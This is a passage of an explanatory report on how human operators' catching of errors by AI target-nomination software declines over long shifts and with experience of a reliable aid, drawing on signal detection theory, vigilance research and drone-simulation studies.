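# How operators' checking of machine-nominated targets changes over long shifts and with experience of a reliable aid

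## What a confirming operator does and how missed errors are counted

Target confirmation is the step in an attack at which a person approves or rejects an object that software has proposed as a target. Drones and satellites collect far more imagery than analysts can watch, so image-recognition software makes the first pass and people check what it marks. Part of their job is to catch its mistakes. It matters whether they catch as many in the sixth hour of a shift as in the first, and as many after two months with software that is nearly always right as on the first day. No armed force has published direct measurements from combat, so the evidence comes from simulations, other occupations in which people check machines, and the testimony of people who have done the work.

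### One confirmation

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each one with a yellow box on the operator's screen. Each boxed object is a nomination, meaning an object the software has flagged as a possible target. Analysts remain responsible for checking the software's label. A user can then select the object, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same interface.

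Confirmation is the operator's decision to approve or reject the nomination. In some configurations, a person has little else to do. In *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan describes software from Palantir, Maven's main supplier, that can carry an attack from sensor to weapon once an operator has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

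Operators may have little time to check each target. The head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that, during an exercise, one targeting cell using Maven had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The time each operator had depends on how many people shared the work.

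Checking targets is a legal duty as well as good practice. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the law of armed conflict allows attackers to directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, these precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target.

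Only laboratory studies record every detail of a confirmation. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 psychology undergraduates each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About every two minutes, a still photograph of terrain joined a queue. A participant who opened it saw two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile, which differed slightly in dimensions and gun-barrel length. The software had drawn red boxes around the tanks it classed as enemies, and it recommended either "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize". The participant confirmed that recommendation or clicked the other option. Each item expired after 20 seconds.

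The participants were students looking at drawn-on tanks, and their answers had no consequences, so the task was very different from work in a targeting cell. But the experimenters knew which tanks were hostile, and missed errors can't be counted without that knowledge.

### Four outcomes and one rate

A nomination is either correct or wrong, and the operator either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

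| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is correct (900) | correct approval: 855 | false rejection: 45 |
| Nomination is wrong (100) | wrong approval: 30 | caught error: 70 |

The catch rate, *C*, is the probability that the operator rejects a nomination given that the nomination is wrong. Here it is 70 out of 100, or 0.7. Psychologists call a wrong approval a commission error. If a share *e* of nominations is wrong, wrong approvals make up *e*(1 − *C*) of all nominations. In the example that is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent.

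The number of wrong approvals is the number of machine errors multiplied by the share the operator misses, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 nominations and the operator catches 70 percent of them, so 30 wrong targets are approved. A software update then halves the errors to 50, but the operator, seeing fewer of them, checks less closely and catches only 40 percent, so 30 wrong targets are still approved. A lower catch rate therefore does not necessarily mean more harm. It may offset some or all of an improvement in the machine, or it may occur without any improvement, in which case wrong approvals rise.

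The table leaves out two cases. The first is an item that times out before the operator decides, which Wohleber et al. count separately as neglect. In their simulation a timeout meant no authorisation, but in a system that goes ahead unless somebody objects, it would count as approval. The second is an enemy tank that the software never marks. This is a real error, but the operator has no nomination to reject, so *C* does not include it.

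Experiments often report measures other than *C*. Wohleber et al. report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, and dependence, the share of recommendations that the participant accepted, right or wrong. Accuracy is a poor substitute for *C* because, when most recommendations are correct, it mostly measures how participants handle correct recommendations. In the illustrative table, accuracy is 92.5 percent (855 plus 70, out of 1,000). If the catch rate fell from 70 to 40 percent and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall only to 89.5 percent.

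With two options per item, though, a little algebra recovers the catch rate. Let *a* be the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. Then:

- accuracy *A* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eC*
- dependence *D* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting *D* from *A* eliminates *a* and leaves *A* − *D* = *e*(2*C* − 1), so *C* = ½ + (*A* − *D*)/(2*e*). In the example, accuracy is 0.925 and dependence is 0.885, so the catch rate is 0.7. If accuracy and dependence fall by the same number of percentage points while the machine's error rate stays the same, the catch rate has not changed, and the operator is rejecting more correct recommendations.

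The formula requires expired items to be counted the same way in both percentages. It also requires a careful definition of an error. In the tank task, a wrong recommendation could be "Do Not Authorize" when a strike was warranted, and an operator who caught that error would approve an attack. Only a wrong "Authorize" corresponds to a wrong nomination.

A harder problem is that the software makes few errors. For one group of participants it was right 86.7 percent of the time, and each participant saw about 60 tank images, so each saw roughly eight wrong recommendations in two hours, or one per quarter-hour block. A single person's catch rate within a block is therefore usually 0 or 100 percent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of errors caught and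 one to the number presented. One caught out of one becomes 75 percent, and none out of one becomes 25 percent. This keeps later calculations finite but adds no information, and the paper recommends estimating across several items. Any claim about how catch rates change over a session therefore requires pooling data from many people or many hours.

### Telling errors apart and being willing to reject

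An operator who rejected every nomination would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every correct nomination. The catch rate therefore has to be read alongside the rate of false rejections. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, uses the two rates to estimate sensitivity and response criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a wrong nomination from a correct one, regardless of how ready they are to reject. Response criterion is how much evidence of error the person requires before rejecting. Accuracy alone mixes the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out.

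The operator in the table rejects 70 percent of wrong nominations and 5 percent of correct ones. Another might reject 95 percent of wrong ones and 30 percent of correct ones. On the theory's standard model, the two have exactly the same sensitivity, but the second rejects on weaker evidence. (The next section has the same arithmetic for people watching for rare events.) A catch rate can therefore fall because the operator no longer sees the difference between a friendly tank and a hostile one, or because the operator still partly sees it but approves the nomination anyway. Sharper imagery might help with the first problem but would do less for the second.

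In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. People who received recommendations shifted their criterion, needing less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked unaided, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the effect of the recommendations.

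In the rest of this report, the signal is a wrong nomination and the "yes" response is a rejection, so a hit is a caught error and a false alarm is a correct nomination rejected. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise treat the machine's error as the thing to detect. Many studies do not, and a reader who uses their numbers without checking the convention will get some of them backwards.

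*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds on the same 2024 paper but defines a hit as following correct advice and a false alarm as following wrong advice. Converting between the two definitions is simple because sensitivity stays the same and only the sign of the criterion changes.

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, people whose own first judgment was correct kept to it against wrong AI advice 80 percent of the time. That rate covers only some of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 23 percent of all cases, and cases where it was wrong and the person was initially right made up about 13 percent. In the rest of the AI's errors, the person had already made the same mistake, and Berger and colleagues assume that nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them. On that assumption, people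 caught nearer 45 percent of all the AI's errors.

The word-puzzle experiment defines a hit differently again, as spotting a theme that is really present, whatever the AI recommended, so a catch rate cannot be derived from its hit rate. The terms used to describe an operator's criterion can also mislead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts a corrected error as a hit, as this report does, but describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", meaning lenient towards the machine's output. An operator who over-relies in this way demands a great deal of evidence before rejecting anything, which signal detection researchers usually call a strict criterion.

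### Trust, dependence and looking

In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Everyday talk of operators "trusting the machine too much" conflates this attitude with decisions and eye movements. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether people act on those intentions.

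Dependence, the share of recommendations accepted, is the behaviour that experiments most easily record. Verification is looking at the underlying evidence before accepting the machine's recommendation. Each of the three can change while the others stay where they were:

- An operator loses trust in the software after a bad week but has 20 seconds per item and a growing queue. Dependence stays high because there is no time to do anything else.
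- Two operators both accept 95 percent of nominations. One studies the imagery each time and agrees with the machine; the other has stopped looking. Dependence is identical, and so is the record of their decisions for as long as the machine makes no mistakes.
- The software gets worse, and an operator who verifies everything rejects more. Dependence falls with no change in how closely that operator looks, and at first perhaps with none in trust.

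The middle case is hard to detect from operators' logs, because a decline in checking doesn't change the approvals until the machine makes a wrong nomination. Researchers call it complacency when a person checks a machine less than its real error rate warrants. A high acceptance rate by itself therefore doesn't show complacency. If a machine is right 95 times in 100, an operator who checks carefully may accept 95 percent of its nominations. Checking can also fail to catch an error, since a participant can look at two nearly identical tanks for the full 20 seconds and still pick the wrong one.

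### Minutes, hours and weeks

A confirming operator's checking can change over minutes, hours or weeks. Within a single watch, or unbroken stretch at the screen, detection of rare events tends to fall as time on task grows. This is called the vigilance decrement, and Wohleber et al. note that in laboratory studies most of the fall typically comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. A break or a change of duty resets this decline. Over a shift, the effects of tiredness, boredom and the time of night accumulate in ways that a short break may not undo. Over weeks of use, the operator gains experience of the machine itself, and rest does not erase the memory that the software was right all last week.

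A single session can hardly separate the effects of fatigue from those of experience with the aid. The students in the drone simulation trained with the aid for about an hour before their two-hour run. By the ninetieth minute of the run, they had worked for an hour and a half without a break and had seen about two and a half hours of the software's successes and failures. A change in their checking at that point could come from fatigue, from what they had learned about the aid, or from both. The word-puzzle study has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Some of its participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present in the second ten puzzles than in the first ten, but the median participant finished in 35 minutes. To separate fatigue from experience, a study has to vary one while holding the other constant, for example by testing rested people who differ only in how long they have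 worked with the machine.

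## Why detection of rare events falls during a watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. On long flights, the longer they watched their screens, the more submarine blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, points out that they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. His 1948 paper began the experimental study of vigilance, which means staying alert for occasional events over a long period.

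### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white dial one step per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in every hundred. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

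Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break came back at their original level. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. When the call came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. But detection did not change when Mackworth warned participants that an imaginary aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. The history of the field in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) classes the telephone call with the rest break, as an interruption, and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

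### How fast the decline comes, and on which tasks

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies on one graph and found a pattern only after grouping them by how well participants detected signals at the start. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points during the watch, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Many studies showed a much larger loss, and about as many showed a smaller one.

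These averages are rough. Few of the studies measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which would exaggerate the later fall. But studies that averaged their results over 20 or 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the decline. The largest losses came in tasks where people had to follow a moving pointer or shift their gaze between positions, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to eye fatigue. An analyst who follows vehicles across live video makes some of the same eye movements.

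The main later synthesis is a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. It measures changes in sensitivity across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, and the average effect size was 0.73 (median 0.55). These figures are usually larger than effect sizes that also count differences between people, because the analysis divided the change between the first and last periods by only the variation left over within people's own scores.

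The size of the fall depended on a combination of three features of the task:

- **Pace.** The event rate is the number of items per minute that a person has to inspect, whether or not they are signals.
- **Comparison.** In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is on the screen together. In a successive task, the person compares what is on the screen with a standard held in memory.
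- **Material.** Some tasks turn on physical differences such as brightness or size, others on symbols such as digits.

A faster pace did the most harm to successive judgments of physical differences, for which the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at 60 items a minute. For simultaneous judgments of symbols, it rose to about 0.5. A faster pace slightly reduced the predicted effect for successive judgments of symbols and simultaneous judgments of physical differences.

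An operator makes a simultaneous judgment when comparing two tanks in the same photograph, and a successive judgment when comparing one tank with a remembered outline. Target confirmation is much slower than the tasks in the meta-analysis, which modelled rates from 5 to 60 items a minute. In the drone simulation by Wohleber and colleagues, a tank image arrived about every two minutes. Extrapolating to such a slow rate is risky, but the trend for successive physical judgments suggests that sensitivity should stay fairly stable. Catch rates could still fall for other reasons.

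### Three ways to miss more errors

Suppose that every nomination gives the operator some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong nominations look worse on average, but the impressions vary, and the two groups overlap. Signal detection theory draws each group as a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The operator rejects any nomination whose impression passes a cutoff. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves, so *c* = 0 is neutral and a positive *c* means that the operator wants more evidence before rejecting. Then:

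- catch rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)
- false rejection rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With *d*′ = 2 and *c* = 0, the operator catches Φ(1), or 84 percent, of wrong nominations and rejects Φ(−1), or 16 percent, of correct ones.

From that starting point, the catch rate can fall because the operator adopts a stricter criterion, loses sensitivity, or has lapses, which means not attending to some items at all. The table applies each change to 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. In the last row, the operator approves one item in five without attending to it and judges the rest as before.

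| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: *d*′ = 2, *c* = 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| Stricter criterion: *c* = 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 31 | 60 |
| Lower sensitivity: *d*′ = 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 23 | 204 |
| Lapses on 20% of items | 67% | 13% | 33 | 114 |

The catch rate falls in every case, but false rejections help to distinguish the causes. They drop when the criterion becomes stricter and rise when sensitivity falls with a neutral criterion. Lapses are harder to identify. In the last row, the operator's sensitivity and criterion were unchanged for the items the operator looked at, but putting the 67 and 13 percent into the standard formulas gives a *d*′ of about 1.6 and a *c* of about 0.35, which wrongly suggests that the operator had become both less sensitive and stricter.

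A stricter criterion can also make the operator's record look better. In the table, it nearly doubles the number of wrong targets approved, yet the share of all decisions that are correct rises from 84 to 91 percent, because correct nominations are far more common than wrong ones. An operator trying only to minimize the total number of mistakes would set *c* even higher, at about 1.1, and would catch only 46 percent of the wrong nominations.

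The remedies differ too. When the criterion has become stricter, the operator still has some sense that the item is wrong but needs a reason to act on it, such as a reminder of how often the software errs or a higher penalty for missing an error. This also leads to more false rejections. When sensitivity has fallen, the same pressure would reduce missed errors only by increasing false rejections, and the operator needs clearer images or a slower pace. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which making sound pulses louder midway through the watch raised detection for the rest of it. Neither remedy does much for an operator who isn't looking, though a break or an interruption might help.

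### Which of the three it is

In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, whose participants watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. Neither result was conclusive, and Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's study.

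In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 more of its applications. The criterion almost always became stricter over time. Sensitivity often held steady, and where it fell significantly, the drop was about 20 percent. Raja Parasuraman then traced the sensitivity losses to fast-paced successive tasks, but in the 1995 meta-analysis sensitivity fell across many kinds of task.

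Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers calculate sensitivity. In many vigilance experiments people make almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has little room to fall. If a person's criterion rises by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the hit rate falls but the recorded false-alarm rate stays at its floor. The usual formulas then give a drop of 0.5 in *d*′ and a rise of only 0.25 in *c*, so a pure change in willingness to respond looks mostly like a loss of ability.

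Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it with words. Participants had to respond to names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included names of animals without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these animal names alone, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that the argument does not justify dismissing sensitivity losses in all cases, but they want the earlier classification of tasks repeated with methods that avoid the artefact. Nobody has done this yet, so the average effect of 0.73 may be too high.

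A better method varies how obvious the signal is. Lapses can then be identified, because a person who isn't attending misses even the easiest signals, whereas a stricter criterion mainly affects the doubtful ones. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. Another group applied it to a large existing dataset and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses.

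McCarley's group has since used a numerical task, reported in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley). Participants saw four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and judged whether they came from a normal source or a signal source with a different average. One trial in five was a signal. From the first four minutes to the last four, participants lapsed more often and became less likely to guess "signal" when guessing. Their estimates of the average also became less noisy, which should have helped. These changes partly cancelled out, and detection barely changed.

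Earlier experiments with symbols gave even less consistent results. In a 1984 study, Joel Warm and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of digits. Detection fell over time under a simple rule and rose under a more complicated one, though another team failed to reproduce the rise. Detection may therefore change differently over a watch for an operator who checks coordinates or a target's listed attributes than for one who studies images.

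The newest experiment is closer to target confirmation in that it required an answer to every item. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images, nine-tenths of them for 1.64 seconds and the rest for 2.04. Participants judged whether each was short or long. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, they detected fewer of the long images and also made fewer false alarms. Their criterion for answering "long" rose, while the change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. They also skipped more items as time went on, but this did not account for the higher criterion. Skips may not capture every lapse, since a participant whose mind had wandered could keep pressing "short" out of habit, which would look much like a stricter criterion.

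A targeting cell's logs would have the same ambiguity, since a stricter criterion and habitual approval both reduce catches and false rejections together.

### Why it happens

The simplest explanation for a stricter criterion is that people learn to expect fewer signals. Experimenters usually train participants with frequent signals and then test them with rare ones. Participants therefore expect and report too many at first, then cut back as they learn the true rate. Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this pattern. On this account, some of the decline is a sensible correction to misleading training. A confirming operator might adjust in the same way after practising on exercises full of planted errors. But expectation does not explain why a half-hour break should restore performance, since people don't forget the signal rate in that time.

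Depletion theory can explain the recovery because it treats attention as a limited supply that monitoring uses up and rest replenishes. For many years, its main rival was the idea that monotonous work gives people too little to do, so their minds wander or they respond mechanically. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes inspecting pictures of factory parts, which flashed up 20 times a minute. One part in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed a key to reject each damaged part. The others pressed it to accept each good part and did nothing when they saw damage, a routine that other researchers had designed to encourage mindless responding.

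Both groups rated the work as highly demanding and reported more distress than people who had sorted cards. If they had withdrawn their effort, they should have rated it as easy, especially those who accepted parts by routine. Detection fell in both groups, but less steeply among those who accepted by routine, which is mildly reassuring for a job in which nearly every answer is "approve". The ratings are weaker evidence for depletion than against withdrawn effort, because work can feel exhausting without any supply running out, for example when people have to force themselves to keep watching something dull.

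Each theory has trouble explaining some results. If boredom were the whole cause, giving people more items to inspect should help, but a faster pace usually makes detection fall more steeply, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment gave nobody a rest, yet detection still jumped, which is hard to explain if the decline comes from used-up mental resources. Studies of complex displays have produced evidence for each theory. In one, detection declined from the first signal onward when people monitored three displays at once. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

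Resource-control theory offers a compromise: people keep their full capacity but gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. This fits the rise in lapses that McCarley and his colleagues have repeatedly found. But like depletion theory, it predicts that judgments should become less precise over time, and in the number experiment they became more precise, although practice may have masked a loss of precision.

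People may also save effort on purpose, as in Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory and what other researchers call "strategic resting". The best evidence comes from timing. People can relax between items that arrive at regular intervals. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, participants had to watch continuously and performed worse. This shows that people benefit from small rests when the task allows them, but not that they choose to miss signals. The wartime radar operators had strong reasons to try as hard as they could, and they still missed more signals as the watch went on.

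None of these theories explains all the results. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that no single theory would, and Klein and Feltmate still think so. In a targeting cell the causes may also overlap, because within the same hour an operator can learn that errors are rare, grow tired of looking for them and start to save effort.

### Whether the display is to blame

The psychologist Peter Hancock has made a more basic objection. In a 2013 article in *American Psychologist*, he called the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters and designers create the problem by compelling people to keep watching displays they have little reason to look at. The decline would then reflect those displays more than any fixed limit of human attention.

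One reply to Hancock is that the radar operators' failures came before the laboratory work. Gyles and colleagues also cite studies that found the decline in more naturalistic tasks, and it appears in other species. Jumping spiders detected about 57 percent of targets in the first four minutes or so of a watch and about 40 percent in the third such period. The effect is therefore not peculiar to Mackworth's clock. Hancock's objection still partly stands, because the wartime radar operators were also required to watch a dull display, and the spiders did not choose their task either.

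Hancock's argument offers little reassurance about operators who confirm nominations, because they cannot choose what the software shows them or when to stop looking. But it does make the size of the decline in the laboratory a poor guide to its size in a targeting cell. Mackworth's participants watched a blank dial on which one movement in a hundred mattered, whereas operators who confirm nominations have more to look at, more time for each item and a software assessment of each one.

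## Hours of confirming machine-marked targets in drone simulations

Drone simulations resemble target confirmation more closely than watching a clock face does, because participants judge pictures of targets, have other work to do and sometimes answer recommendations from software. Few published simulations last long enough to show much change with time on task. The tank experiment by Wohleber and colleagues most closely matches the confirming operator's job, and its results do not follow the usual vigilance curve.

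### Two hours of authorizing strikes

Wohleber and colleagues designed the work to be dull. The four drones flew their routes automatically, and the participant received about two jobs a minute. The two top-priority jobs were checking the tank photographs, each within 20 seconds, and counting the diamonds among 19 to 26 green symbols on a map. For the count, the software suggested a number, and the participant had 30 seconds to accept it or choose another. In between, participants clicked on unidentified aircraft, checked pairs of digits, listened for call signs and answered chat messages.

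The software was right 86.7 percent of the time on both main tasks for 67 of the 131 students, and 60 percent of the time for the other 64. The table gives the change in accuracy since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Minutes | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Tanks, 60% aid | Counting, 86.7% aid | Counting, 60% aid |
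|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 | −0.49* | −0.95* |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37* | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* | −0.81* | −1.05* |
| 60–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* | −0.07 | −0.40* |
| 75–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* | 0.18 | −0.39* |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28* | 0.11 |

With the 60 percent aid, accuracy on the tanks held for 45 minutes, then stayed below its starting level for the next hour, ending almost two standard deviations down. With the better aid, accuracy dipped early, recovered, and fell again between 60 and 90 minutes. Accuracy on the easier counting task mostly recovered in the second hour. A half-hour test is long enough to catch most of the loss in standard vigilance tasks, but it would have missed the largest losses on the tanks.

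Some of the variation between blocks probably comes from the images. Each block contained only seven to nine tank photographs, so one extra wrong recommendation lowered the software's accuracy in that block by more than ten percentage points. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that the software's reliability varied somewhat between blocks. If everyone flew the same scenario, averaging over more people would not remove that unevenness. The counting results seem to show this effect. Both groups did badly from 15 to 30 minutes, better in the next block and badly again in the one after, which is an odd pattern for fatigue. The fall on the tanks with the 60 percent aid is harder to explain this way because it lasted for four blocks in a row. But the figure of −1.99 comes from a single block, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

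In the last 15 minutes, accuracy on the tanks returned to its starting level in both groups. Psychologists have known of this "end spurt" since the 1960s. It appears when people can tell that the work is nearly over, and these participants could see on the map how close the drones were to the end of their routes. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that the work had slowly drained the participants' attention and that a burst of motivation compensated for this. The participants may equally have been holding back effort until then. Either way, comparing only the first and last quarter-hours would have shown no loss of accuracy. Operators with a fixed finishing time might show the same recovery, but those on an open-ended mission would not know when the end was near.

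The participants' ratings suggest that they were losing interest in the task more than struggling with it. Their engagement, which combined energy, motivation and alertness, fell by 1.3 standard deviations over the session. Their distress did not rise, and they rated the workload at only 32 out of 100 with the better aid and 40 with the worse one. After 45 minutes they also let more images expire unopened.

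### Why participants followed the software less

On the tank task, participants in both groups depended on the aid less as the two hours went on, and the drop was larger with the 60 percent aid. Wohleber and colleagues had expected tired participants to save effort by accepting more recommendations. At the start, participants accepted more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted fewer than it justified.

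They suggest that judging the software's advice is an extra task, so tired participants ignore the recommendation and just look at the tanks, even though the advice would have helped. The experiment could not test this explanation because it recorded only participants' final answers, not how they reached them. Participants who reported less engagement or more distress did not differ in how much they depended on the software, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

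Learning could explain part of the fall in dependence. The 60 percent aid was wrong on about 24 of 60 images, so participants who trusted it too much at first had plenty of reason to trust it less. That would also explain why dependence fell further with the worse aid, but not why participants eventually accepted too few recommendations. Expired images may also have contributed. The paper's definitions don't specify whether an expired image counts as a recommendation not accepted. If it does, dependence would fall as neglect rose, even if participants disagreed with the software no more often.

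The fall in accuracy has to be read alongside the fall in dependence, because the catch rate depends on the gap between the two, as the first section showed. In an invented example with the 60 percent aid, accuracy is 70 percent at both the start and the end, while dependence drops from 65 to 55 percent. The catch rate then rises from 56 to 69 percent, and the share of correct recommendations that participants accept falls from 79 to 71 percent. In the experiment's last block, accuracy was also back at its starting level and dependence was lower. If the software made errors equally often in the first and last blocks, participants were catching more of them at the end than at the beginning.

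In the hour before that, accuracy and dependence were both down. If they fell by the same number of percentage points, participants caught as many of the machine's errors as before, and accuracy fell only because they overruled more correct recommendations. They caught fewer errors only if accuracy fell further than dependence. The experiment therefore clearly showed that decisions got worse for a while, but not that people caught fewer of the machine's errors. It also did not separate wrong recommendations to strike from wrong recommendations to hold fire.

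The same research group made the work hard instead of dull in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2019), which gave 101 students either a lighter or a heavier load of drone tasks. Again contrary to the researchers' expectations, overloaded participants tended to depend less on the fairly reliable software. Conscientious people were especially likely to overrule it, apparently because they took charge themselves. Giving the software a larger role increased dependence but did not make the work feel lighter. Both experiments are therefore evidence against a simple rule that people under strain let the machine decide, but they used the same simulator and the same kind of participant, so neither independently confirms the other.

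### Aids that are right far more often

The 60 percent aid is a poor model of mostly correct software. Wohleber and colleagues chose it to contrast sharply with the better aid, and a review of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that an aid less than 70 percent reliable was worse than none. The 86.7 percent aid is more relevant, though it was still wrong on the tanks about once every 15 minutes.

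At the same pace, an aid that was right 99 percent of the time would make one error every 200 minutes on average, and slightly more than half of the participants would finish a two-hour run without seeing one. At 99.9 percent, the aid would make an error about once every 33 hours of work. People who never see the software fail have little reason to stop following it, so I would not call falling dependence a general effect of long hours.

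The comparison between the two groups suggests the same thing, since dependence fell less with the more reliable aid. Two levels of reliability are too few to show at what level dependence would stop falling or start to rise. The next section covers experiments with longer runs of correct advice.

Loss of engagement seems more likely to carry over, because it came from dull work rather than the software's mistakes. With a very reliable aid, though, it would barely lower accuracy.

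### Soldiers watching a map for four hours

US drone crews often work eight-hour shifts, and the Army's aeromedical laboratory wanted to know how soon their performance drops. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) put 22 soldiers, who were not specifically drone operators, in a training simulator for Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. The soldiers watched a map of friendly and hostile symbols on a tablet, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile one appeared. No software proposed targets, so the study measured unaided detection.

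A 15-minute break divided the four hours into two halves. Events came at 4 a minute in one half and 19 a minute in the other. Some soldiers started with the slow half and others with the fast one.

At the slow pace, accuracy was about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15 and roughly 80 percent for the remaining hour and a half. With 60 events per quarter-hour, mistakes rose from about 5 to 12. At the fast pace, accuracy averaged 91 percent and did not fall significantly. Across both paces, response times rose from 1.04 seconds in the first quarter-hour to 1.28 seconds by 45 minutes, then levelled off.

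Kelley and colleagues summarize this as a decline that begins after 15 minutes and levels off by 45 minutes at both paces. This summary fits the response times better than the accuracy. They also describe responses as slower at the slow pace, but the averages they give alongside are 1.05 seconds for the slow pace and 1.45 seconds for the fast one.

The evidence that accuracy fell at the slow pace on the first day is fairly thin. An analysis of both paces together found no significant effect, and the separate analysis of the slow pace only just reached the usual threshold for significance. When the soldiers returned for a second day, some of them with an added task or exposure to bright light, accuracy fell at the fast pace too. The first day's result is still interesting because it reverses the usual laboratory pattern, in which a faster pace does more harm, perhaps because the soldiers had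 too little to do at the slow pace.

The soldiers' accuracy also fell much sooner than the students' did on the tanks. One likely reason is that the soldiers had to notice changes as they happened, whereas the students could open a photograph and study it. An operator whose nominations wait in a queue is more like the students. Nobody in the Army study watched for more than two hours without a break, so the study gives no evidence about a third or fourth continuous hour.

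### When the operator can act on a detection

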